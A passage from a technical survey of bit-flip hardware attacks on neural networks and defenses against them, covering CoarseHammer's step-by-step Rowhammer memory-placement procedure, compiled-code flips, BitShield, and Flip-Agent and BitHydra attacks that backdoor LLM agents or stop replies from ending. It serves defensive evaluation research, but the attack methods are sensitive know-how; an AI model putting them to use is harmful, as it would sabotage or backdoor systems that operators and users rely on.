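A backdoor needs a more careful flip, since a weight of 10³⁷ would also ruin predictions on clean images. OneFlip (2025) changes a lower exponent bit of a weight in the final layer. For example, a weight of 0.09, or 1.44 × 2⁻⁴, has exponent bits 01111011 (123). Changing the last 0 to 1 gives 127 and raises the weight to 1.44, which is sixteen times as large but still plausible. The attacker then designs a trigger that drives up the one value this weight multiplies. Moving the weights works well against this attack because the flip lands on a weight that the trigger does not feed, and the change is too small to do much damage there. This fits the earlier result that OneFlip failed completely against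 ObfusBFA. Shuffling a floating-point model is therefore a reasonable defense against a backdoor but a poor one against sabotage.

### Attacking a quantized network without its weights

Quantized convolutional networks usually store their biases as 32-bit integers, because a rounding error in a bias would shift every output it is added to, and there are too few biases for their size to matter. Language models often keep the weights of their normalization layers, which rescale values between other layers, in 32-bit floating point. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) develops Abumandour's 2024 work on random flips in such numbers into a full attack, CoarseHammer.

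CoarseHammer needs to know the network's architecture but not its weights, gradients or data. The attacker lists the small high-precision tensors (blocks of numbers stored together) and accepts a flip in any of their bits. Flipping bit *k* of an integer bias with step size *s* changes the bias by *s* × 2ᵏ, regardless of its value. A flip in a high bit pushes the whole channel to its maximum or minimum for every input. In a ResNet-18, one random flip in these tensors lowered accuracy by a median of 75 points, while a random flip in the 8-bit weights had a median effect of zero.

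Abumandour and colleagues tested six convolutional networks and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. In simulations where every chosen bit flips, the attack reduced each convolutional network to chance accuracy within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs, and each language model within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs. The median successful run needed at most 24 flips. When they instead spread 64 random flips over all the parameters, median accuracy barely changed in five of the six convolutional networks, but only because nearly all the flips hit 8-bit weights.

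The physical attack is also easier when the attacker doesn't need to flip a specific bit. Suppose the attacker has searched one gigabyte of memory, or 262,144 pages, for weak cells, and only one cell in 100 million is weak. The chance that some page has a weak cell at one exact position is 262,144 / 100,000,000, or 0.26%. If any of 1,000 positions would work, the chance is about 93%. In simulated memory with weak cells this rare, DeepHammer and the 2019 search never reduced any of the six convolutional networks to chance accuracy, while CoarseHammer succeeded in up to 84% of runs.

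The team also carried out the attack on a desktop computer with current software and a Rowhammer countermeasure in its memory:

1. Search the attacker's own memory for pages with weak cells.
2. Load a dummy model with the same shapes and random weights, and record when the program requests memory for each target tensor.
3. Release the weak pages just before the victim makes those requests. Linux hands out the most recently released page first, so the victim's tensors land on them.
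4. Hammer all the released pages, without knowing which tensor is on which.

Linux randomizes the addresses of a program's memory, so the target tensors moved from one load to the next. To compensate, the attacker placed weak pages at several likely positions. With 16 such pages, the median attack reduced all four language models to 25% accuracy on a multiple-choice test, which is chance level. A ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 95.9% to 9.3%, and a ResNet-50's from 96.1% to 21.6%.

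### Would hiding or moving the weights stop it?

Hiding the weights would not help, since the attacker never reads them. Morphence and the fork models make new secret weights by adding noise and retraining, but they keep the architecture, so the targets stay the same. Abumandour and colleagues tested a similar case by fine-tuning the six convolutional networks for 50 epochs while the attacker flipped up to four bits per epoch. Every run on four of the networks ended at chance accuracy. Retraining repaired part of the damage in the other two, but 92% of the ResNet-18 runs and 44% of the ResNet-50 runs reached chance accuracy at some point. A pool of models forces the attacker to damage each one separately, but for four of the six networks the median successful run took only two to four flips.

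Abumandour and colleagues argue that moving the weights would not help either, because CoarseHammer does not depend on the positions that HammerDodger and ObfusBFA change. They did not test this, and the argument needs to be assessed separately for each defense.

HammerDodger reorders channels, so a flip aimed at one channel's bias hits another bias in the same tensor, which helps the attacker just as much. Its monitor is more useful, because accuracy this low should trigger a reload. But if the clean copy is loaded into the same weak pages, the attacker can hammer them again, and the model might spend much of its time reloading.

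With ObfusBFA, a flip in a dummy channel's bias does nothing, but the share of flips wasted this way is only the share of channels that are dummies. The padding could have a larger, unintended benefit because it changes the tensors' shapes at every load, and the attacker needs those shapes to predict when the program will request memory for each tensor. It is uncertain how much this would delay the attack, because an attacker who knows the padding rules could profile many padded versions and look for positions they share.

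Refreshing the rows that hold the target tensors looks more promising. These tensors took up 9 to 50 pages on average in the convolutional networks and 142 to 289 in the language models, well within the number of rows DNN-Defender can handle. The defender would have to add these tensors to the list by hand, because the search that builds it considers only weights.

Randomness could also help in the operating system. According to Abumandour and colleagues, reusing released pages in random order would prevent the attacker from placing the tensors on weak memory cells. This needs no new hardware but would slow the system somewhat and fragment the memory.

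The tests did not include random exits. CoarseHammer prioritizes the smallest tensors, and early layers usually have the fewest channels and so the fewest biases. Its preferred targets therefore tend to lie on most or all paths in a network like Aegis, apart from the final layer's biases, which number one per class.

Some attacks that work without the victim's weights are still vulnerable to a moving-target defense. Abumandour and colleagues describe *Invisible Hands*, which ranks the weights of a public language model with the same architecture as the victim, then flips the same bits in the victim. This attack needs exact positions, so shuffling should disrupt it.

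### Flips in the program code

A deep-learning compiler turns a network into a standalone program, with the weights stored as data and the network's structure written into the machine code. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* examined 16 such programs from two widely used compilers, TVM and Glow. In each program, between 0.5% and 7.5% of the code bits were critical, meaning that flipping any one of them ruined the model. The average program had 16,599 critical bits.

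In one example, a single bit flip made a program skip a layer's computation. Before computing a layer, each thread checks whether it has any work to do. The flip made this check read the wrong register, one that always holds a very large number, so the check found no work for any thread.

The attacker does not need the weights, because many critical bits depend only on the network's structure. About half of the critical bits in one program were also critical in two others that had the same structure but different training data. The attacker trains ten networks with the victim's structure on fake data, compiles them and keeps the bits that are critical in all ten. About 70% of these bits were also critical in the victim, compared with 2% of randomly chosen bits.

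In real DDR4 memory, the attack reduced nine programs to roughly 10% accuracy with 1.4 flips on average over five runs each, and none crashed. The three quantized programs needed 1.4 to 1.6 flips. Finding the bits took about 41 hours per program, but the result applies to any model with the same structure.

Aegis might still work for such programs, even though the compilers do not support its random exits. A developer could probably compile the network in pieces and have an ordinary program choose the exits at random. Nearly every path would still include the code for the early layers, though, and attackers could also target the code that chooses the exits.

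Shared code is also a problem for a pool of models. Abumandour and colleagues cite FrameFlip, which flips a bit in the mathematics library that a framework such as PyTorch uses. The attacker must flip one specific bit but doesn't need to know the weights or the architecture. Ten separate models that run on the same library all depend on that bit.

Moving the code around should help more. ObfusBFA inserts do-nothing instructions into compiled programs, which shifts the critical bits. A misplaced flip would then ruin the model about 2% of the time instead of 70%, which is still far more dangerous than a random flip in 8-bit weights. Fifty such flips would have a 64% chance of hitting at least one critical bit, although that many changes to the code might crash the program.

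### BitShield's answer

The same group responded with *BITSHIELD* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which checks for damage instead of hiding the target. With every prediction, the program computes how strongly the final layer's weights would have to change to turn the prediction into a random guess, and adds up the sizes of these changes. It reports an attack if the total lies outside the range seen on training data, widened by a safety margin.

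An attacker could try to disable the check by flipping a bit in the check's code. To prevent this, the compiler scrambles some of the numbers used in the check with a checksum of the correct code. At run time, the program unscrambles them with a checksum of the current code. If any code bit has changed, the numbers come out wrong and the check reports an attack. The program also compares the checksums before each layer and stops if they differ.

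Chen and colleagues simulated 7,500 attacks on ten protected programs, assuming the attackers had full knowledge of the defense. They counted an attack as successful if it lowered accuracy by at least 3% without being detected or causing a crash.

| Outcome | Share of attacks |
|---|---|
| Detected | 63.1% |
| Attacker found no usable flips | 32.5% |
| Too little damage | 1.9% |
| Successful | 2.5% |

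The attackers avoided flips that would raise an alarm, so many of those who found no usable flip probably failed because of the defense. On unprotected programs, 98.75% of attacks succeeded. On protected programs, none of the attacks on the code succeeded, but 7.48% of the attacks on weights did, leaving an average accuracy of 54%. When the attacker was willing to avoid up to 90% of the weight bits that affect the check, the success rate rose to 15.3%. The protected programs ran 2.47% slower on average.

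The weight attacker used the 2019 untargeted search. A backdoor would be a harder test, because clean images pass through the damaged network almost normally and a triggered image may produce a confident answer that looks ordinary. BitShield does not repair the damage, so the operator has to reload the program. It also covers only compiled programs, which excludes the many models that run directly in PyTorch and language models that run in llama.cpp.

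### Language models

Random flips do somewhat more harm to 8-bit language models than to 8-bit image classifiers. In the CoarseHammer tests, 64 flips spread over all the parameters reduced a language model to chance in up to 12.5% of runs. Flips in the high-precision numbers cannot account for most of these failures. Those numbers make up less than 0.04% of the parameter bits, so 64 random flips would hit one of them in at most 2.5% of runs. Some flips in ordinary weights must therefore have been very damaging.

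Larger models also take longer to shuffle. HammerDodger took 14.36 milliseconds to shuffle a ResNet-18 with about 12 million weights. At that speed, a model with 7 billion 8-bit weights would take more than eight seconds, but the defense relies on one shuffle per second. The defender would have to shuffle less often or shuffle only part of the model.

*Targeted Bit-flip Attacks on LLM-based Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Flip-Agent, an attack on agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps and call outside tools such as shopping sites. The attack makes the agent misbehave when a trigger word appears. For example, the agent always recommends one brand to a user who asks for sneakers. The trigger can also appear in the agent's intermediate data, such as a list of products, or make the agent use a particular shopping site without changing the final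 answer.

To find the bits, the attacker ranks the weights by their influence on the goal, tries flips in the 50 most influential, keeps the best flip, and repeats the search. Part of the goal is to increase the model's attention to the trigger, which otherwise has too little influence among the other words. The table gives the results with 50 flips on 8-bit models, with six language models in each test.

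| Attack | Success when the trigger appears | Unchanged answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the user's request | 92.6–99.2% | 90–100% |
| Trigger in intermediate data | 22.2–94.4% | 75–95% |
| Redirected tool call | 67.3–100% | 90–98% |

Nearly all the figures in the last column are multiples of five, which suggests small test sets, so differences of a few points mean little. TBT did poorly on the same agents, with success rates between 0% and 55.6% when the trigger was in the user's request, because the attacker could not design a trigger, as is possible with images, and had to rely on words that users would type anyway.

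Wang and colleagues think that defenses that change the structure of image networks, such as Aegis, are unsuitable for agents. Their opinion carries some weight because Jialai Wang is the first author of both the Aegis and Flip-Agent papers, but they give no test results to support it. They did test a defender who knows exactly which bits Flip-Agent would choose and protects up to 100 of them. The attack found other bits and still succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model.

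Some attacks on language models need far fewer bit flips. *BitHydra* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) prevents a model from ending its answers, so that every reply uses as much of the operator's computing time as possible. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops when it picks an end token. The score of the end token is the product of one row of the output layer and the model's current internal state. BitHydra flips bits only in that row, so the relative probabilities of all the other tokens stay the same and the text remains fairly coherent.

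In ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters, one to four bit flips made 90% to 100% of replies run to the limit of 2,048 tokens. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters needed one flip, and its average reply grew from 260 tokens to 2,048. Yan and colleagues chose that flip using four prompts, and it worked on all 100 test prompts. Fine-tuning to change the weights reduced the share of replies that reached the limit only to 81–94% in the three models they tested.

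One of the ten models in BitHydra, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through a few of its many parallel blocks. This routing did not stop the attack. Two bit flips made 98% of the model's replies endless, because every token passes through the same output layer whichever blocks come before it. Random exits or randomly skipped layers would have the same weakness if they all led to one output layer.

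Shuffling might do better. It would move the flip to another weight in the same row. There, the flip would be about as likely to raise the end token's score as to lower it, because the values in a language model's internal state can be positive or negative.

With separate output layers, a model that draws a new path for every token would make many draws per reply, which changes how often randomness helps. If a flipped weight lies on the path in a tenth of draws, a 50-token reply has a 99.5% chance of passing through it at least once. This favors an attacker like Flip-Agent's, because one wrong token may be enough. Once the reply has started to name a brand, even an undamaged path will usually finish the name. Drawing a new path for every token hinders BitHydra, which has to suppress the end token every time the model would otherwise stop. With one damaged and one intact output layer, drawn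 with equal probability, the model would probably stop soon after its natural ending.

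## Attacks that optimize over every random path

An adaptive attacker cannot predict which path the next input will take but can work out how likely each path is. The best plan is then the set of flips that does the most damage on average. Suppose path *r* has probability p(r), and L(F, r) is the attacker's loss when the flips in set F are in memory and the input takes path *r*. The expected-loss attack looks for the set F, no larger than the flip budget, that minimizes

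Σᵣ p(r) · L(F, r).

No published test of random exits has solved exactly this problem. Wang and colleagues' adaptive attacks on Aegis add up the losses at all exits with equal weight, regardless of how often images use each exit. Researchers who study adversarial inputs have worked on the same problem for years, with an attacker who changes pixels instead of weights, and some of their results apply to flipped bits.

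### Averaging gradients over paths

Most bit-flip attacks rank bits by their gradients. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can compute one gradient per path and combine them:

gradient for bit *b* = Σᵣ p(r) · (gradient of L(F, r) for bit *b*).

A bit that is not on a path has a gradient of zero on that path. Suppose a bit in the classifier at exit 7 has a gradient of 8, but images leave at that exit in only one of 16 inferences. A bit in the first layer has a gradient of 2 on every path. Averaged over all inferences, the gradients are 0.5 and 2, so the attacker flips the first-layer bit. An attacker who sampled only one path and drew exit 7 would have picked the exit-7 bit.

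If there are too many paths to compute them all, the attacker can average over a random sample. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that ten samples per step were enough against one randomized network. With 16 equally likely exits that have separate classifiers, ten samples would miss any given exit 52% of the time. The attacker doesn't need to sample in that case, because a single pass through the whole network gives the outputs of all 16 exits, and the attacker can calculate how often an image leaves at each. For a pool of ten models, the attacker runs each model once, which takes ten passes.

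This computation happens on the attacker's machine and uses no flips. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is no more robust if an attack on it takes ten seconds to compute instead of one. The flip budget is a more meaningful limit than computing time, because every flip takes physical work on the victim's machine.

Their study covers nine defenses against adversarial examples from a 2018 machine-learning conference. Seven relied on depriving the attacker of useful gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. One of the broken defenses, stochastic activation pruning, randomly sets some neurons to zero in each layer. Its designers had tested it against an attack that took a single step along the gradient. The new attack averaged gradients over ten random draws and reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. Accuracy was still below 10% when an attack had to fool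 the network ten times out of ten to count as successful.

Another defense enlarges each image by a random amount, up to about a tenth, and places it at a random position in a slightly larger frame, which gives 12,528 combinations. Its designers thought that attacking a large number of combinations at once was computationally impossible. Their strongest attack used a small fixed set of combinations and left the network 32.8% accurate. Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations at every step and reduced the accuracy to 0.0%. They again counted an image as a success only if it fooled the network in all ten tries.

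Both defenses have a huge number of random variants but only one set of weights, so one change to the image can work on nearly all of them. According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), papers on randomized defenses now have to test against such attacks. Papers on bit-flip defenses rarely include such tests.

### Separate weights and shared weights

The number of flips needed to attack every path depends on whether the paths share the weights that the attacker flips. If a network has 16 exits whose classifiers have separate weights, the attacker has to corrupt each classifier. If each exit is used in a sixteenth of inferences and corrupting its classifier takes ten flips, an attacker with 50 flips can corrupt five exits, and the attack succeeds in 5/16 of inferences, or 31%. Succeeding in every inference takes 160 flips.

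Suppose instead that ten flips in the first layer make every exit give the attacker's label. The attack then succeeds every time, and the 16 exits protect the network no better than a single exit would.

A weight between exits 8 and 9 is used in half of all inferences, so an attacker who could corrupt all the later exits from there would succeed 50% of the time. With a budget of 50 flips, a shared layer is the better target if the flips there corrupt at least six exits. Corrupting several exits at once is harder for a backdoor than for sabotage, because the flips have to produce the same chosen label at several depths. When Wang and colleagues confined an attack to the first three layers of Aegis, it succeeded on 23% to 52% of triggered images.

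Aegis does not use its exits equally, which helps the attacker. Suppose the program draws three of 16 exits for each input, and the attacker corrupts five exits so that each gives a confident wrong label. The table shows how often the attack succeeds.

| Corrupted exits | Image that every classifier was confident about | Image that no classifier was confident about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 70.5% | 70.5% |
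| 12 to 16 | 1.8% | 70.5% |

An easy image leaves at the shallowest exit drawn, so it reaches one of the last five exits only if all three drawn exits are among them, which happens in 10 of the 560 possible draws. For a hard image, only the corrupted exits are confident, so it leaves at a corrupted exit whenever the draw includes at least one.

An attack with 50 flips can therefore succeed 71% of the time or 2% of the time, depending on where the attacker puts them. A loss that weights all exits equally does not account for this difference. The example also shows that the path probabilities change during the attack, because corrupting a classifier changes its confidence and therefore how many images exit there. An attacker who wants an accurate average has to recalculate p(r) after every flip.

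### Repeated queries and votes

A flipped bit stays flipped until someone reloads the weights, but the program picks a new random path for every query. An attacker can therefore flip the bits once and keep querying until the attack succeeds. If an attack succeeds in 5/16 of inferences, five queries with the same image produce at least one wrong label with probability 1 − (11/16)⁵, or 85%. Repeated queries matter most where a single success is enough, for example at a door that opens when a face matches.

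Repeated attempts weaken randomized defenses against altered inputs in the same way. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) tests randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Accuracy fell as the attacker made more attempts. Repetition did not reduce the accuracy of a deterministic version, which always gives the same answer for the same image. The randomized version was less robust than the deterministic one even with 100 noisy copies per answer.

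A system could compute the path from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always takes the same path. An attacker could still get a different path by changing one pixel.

The network can also vote, drawing five exits independently and returning the majority label. An attacker with 50 flips then succeeds when at least three of the five draws land on corrupted exits. The probability of this is 18%, compared with 31% for a single draw. If the five exits must all be different, it is 14%. The table extends the calculation to other budgets, still at ten flips per exit. It assumes that intact exits agree on the right label. The last column is for a network in which all 16 exits always vote.

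| Flips | One exit, one query | One exit, at least one success in five queries | Majority of five random exits | Majority of all 16 exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18.8% | 64.6% | 4.9% | 0% |
| 50 | 31.3% | 84.6% | 18.0% | 0% |
| 90 | 56.3% | 98.4% | 61.6% | 100% |
| 120 | 75.0% | 99.9% | 89.6% | 100% |

Voting helps the defender when the attacker controls fewer than half of the exits and helps the attacker when they control more than half. Even with voting, an attacker can still succeed by submitting the same image repeatedly. An attacker with 50 flips who submits an image five times to the network with five random votes gets at least one wrong label 63% of the time.

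A vote by all the exits is the strongest option against small attack budgets because it is deterministic, so repeated queries don't help the attacker. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) generalizes this idea for altered inputs. The defender draws the random numbers once, before deployment, and always returns the majority label over those draws. With enough draws, this fixed classifier does about as well as the random one, and the number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the attack set.

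For flipped weights, though, fixing a small number of draws would be a mistake if the attacker can learn them. If the same five exits always vote, an attacker can defeat the vote by corrupting three of them, which takes 30 flips, compared with 90 for the full vote.

Voting also removes most of Aegis's speed advantage. The deepest of five random exits is about exit 14 on average, while a single random exit averages 8.5, so images would pass through most of the network. Voting also doesn't help if the bit flips are in a layer that all the voting exits share.

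### When the average loss misleads

The case for choosing at random between complete models rests partly on a proof by Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*. They treat adversarial examples as a game in which the attacker is penalized slightly for every image changed, or for the size of the change. In that game, any single model does worse than some random mixture of that model and a second one that responds to the best attack on it.

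They illustrate this with a set of points, eight of which an attacker can push across a classifier's boundary. Moving the boundary, as adversarial training does, blocks five of these attacks but creates four new ones, which leaves seven. Choosing at random between the old classifier and a new one makes six of the original eight attacks work only half the time, while the other two still always succeed. It also adds three new attacks that work half the time, so the average number of successful attacks is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5.

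Pinot and colleagues then built such mixtures from real networks. On CIFAR-10, a mixture of two models kept 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained model. The attacker knew the probability of each model and maximized the exact average loss, so the test looked thorough.

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) describes the proof as applying to "regularized" attackers, meaning those subject to the penalty. An attacker with a flip budget faces a hard limit instead of a penalty per image, so the proof doesn't directly cover bit flips. The practical result did not hold up for long.

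*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the average-loss attack itself was flawed. Suppose two simple classifiers can each be fooled by a small change to the image, but in different directions. The average gradient points between those directions, and a change along it may fool neither classifier, whereas a change aimed at one of them would succeed half the time.

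Their own attack, ARC, takes the models one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be chosen. For each model, it estimates the change to the input that would fool it, combines this with the change found so far and scales the result to the permitted size. It keeps the new change only if the average accuracy does not go up. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-20 pair on CIFAR-10 under attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel value.

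| Defense and attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| One adversarially trained model, standard attack | 45.7% |
| Random pair, average-loss attack | 61.1% |
| Random pair, average-loss attack with ten random restarts | 63.0% |
| Random pair, ARC | 40.7% |

The pair was worse than the single model for all five network types that Dbouk and Shanbhag tested on CIFAR-10, under both of their limits on the size of the change. Restarting the average-loss attack from ten random points did not help, because a better average loss does not necessarily mean a higher success rate.

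The same thing can happen with flipped weights. Suppose an attacker has ten flips and the model has two equally likely exits. At each exit, the right label's score starts 9.5 above the target's, and each flip reduces this lead by 1, so corrupting either exit takes all ten flips. With the two-class cross-entropy loss, ln(1 + eˡᵉᵃᵈ), the two ways of using the flips compare as follows.

| Flips at each exit | Lead at each exit | Average loss | Attack success |
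|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 4.51 | 0% |
| 10 and 0 | −0.5 and 9.5 | 4.99 | 50% |

The average loss is lowest for the split that never works. Wang and colleagues' adaptive losses also sum cross-entropy terms over many exits, so some of their attacks may have spread 50 flips over too many exits. An attacker can avoid this by measuring the success rate directly and finishing one exit before starting the next, as ARC does with models. If exits differ in how often images use them or how many flips they need, the attacker gains most by starting with the exits that handle the most inferences per flip needed.

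Athalye and colleagues recommend a related check: running several attacks and counting the best one for each image. Wang and colleagues report each attack's average separately. Some images that resisted TBT may have failed under ProFlip, so the share of images that at least one attack could fool may be higher than either figure.

### How much a random choice can help

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out exactly when a random choice between two models helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which the attacker can fool each model alone. Let R be the share on which the attacker can fool either model, but not both with the same change. The random choice beats the better model only if

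R > |η₁ − η₂|.

The defender's best choice is then to pick between the two models with a fair coin toss, and the attacker succeeds on a fraction ½(η₁ + η₂ − R) of images. If the condition fails, the defender should always use the better model.

For a larger pool with the models sorted from most to least robust, the attacker's success rate is at least the smallest of η₁, η₂/2, η₃/3 and so on. This bound shows that the 61.1% accuracy originally reported for the ResNet-20 pair was impossible. The second model is fooled on every image when attacked alone, so η₂/2 is 50%, and η₁ is at least 54%. No random mixture of the two could therefore have kept more than 50% accuracy.

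These results are about altered inputs, but the argument depends only on which models each attack can fool. It therefore also holds for flipped bits when the attacker can choose new flips for each image, as TA-LBF does. In the Aegis tests on undefended CIFAR-10 models, TA-LBF with 50 flips succeeded on 100% of images against ResNet-32 and 70.2% against VGG-16. If the budget covers only one model, R is 70.2%, well above the 29.8-point difference between the two success rates. Choosing between the models by coin toss is then the best defense, and the attacker succeeds on 50% of images.

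Solving the payoff table for these two models in the style of MTDeep instead gives a mix that draws the ResNet-32 only 41% of the time and limits the attacker to 41% success. But that calculation assumes the attacker targets one model for all victim images. An attacker who plans each image separately would attack the VGG-16 wherever that works and the ResNet-32 otherwise, and would succeed on about 54% of images. The uneven mix is better suited to backdoors, where one set of flips must work on every image.

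An attacker who alters inputs can usually fool more than one model with the same change. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested a pool of three models whose training made them respond differently to attacks. Each model was about 87% accurate on images altered to fool one of the others, so changes made for one model rarely transferred to another. If each change could fool only one model, a randomly chosen model would be right about two-thirds of the time on most images. The pool's accuracy was 43.4% under the average-loss attack and 14.9% under ARC, so a single change made by ARC usually fooled more than one model.

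Separately stored models avoid this problem when the attacker flips bits, but the advantage shrinks as the number of flips grows. With 16 exits, each of which the attacker can corrupt, the bound is 1/16, or 6%. An attacker with enough flips for only one exit does no better than that, but the 50 flips in the earlier example are enough to corrupt five exits and succeed 31% of the time.

Random choice does help a little against altered inputs if the defender trains the models for it. Dbouk and Shanbhag add models one by one and train each on examples that attack the whole pool. With five ResNet-20s, accuracy under ARC on CIFAR-10 rose from 42.0% for one model to 47.4%. Training five models separately from different random starting points gave 45.8%. If all five were as robust as the first, the bound would allow up to 88%, far above what anyone has achieved against altered inputs.

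### Random positions in memory

When a defense moves the weights, the attacker has to average over something different than when it randomizes exits. A random exit is chosen after the flip and changes with every query. Random positions determine which weight the flip hits, and the damage then stays in that weight. Repeating a query against random positions therefore gains the attacker nothing, but hammering again after the weights have moved might help.

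In the 16-channel HammerDodger example, where a weight returns to its place once in 256 shuffles on average, an attacker who hammers the same cell after each of 256 shuffles has a 63% chance of hitting the intended weight at least once. An attacker who cannot see the layout would also damage many other weights. This damage might ruin a backdoor, but it would suit an attacker who only wants to lower accuracy.

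An expected-loss attack on such a defense would look for addresses where a flip does the most harm, averaged over the weights that might be stored there. Small early layers are likely candidates in quantized networks. In floating-point networks, top exponent bits are good targets almost anywhere. A backdoor requires changing particular weights, so its average effect over many layouts should be close to zero unless the attacker can see where those weights are.

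The tests of HammerDodger and ObfusBFA did not include such an attack. DeepShuffle's adaptive test comes closest, but its attacker had no copy of the weights and so could not calculate the average in advance.
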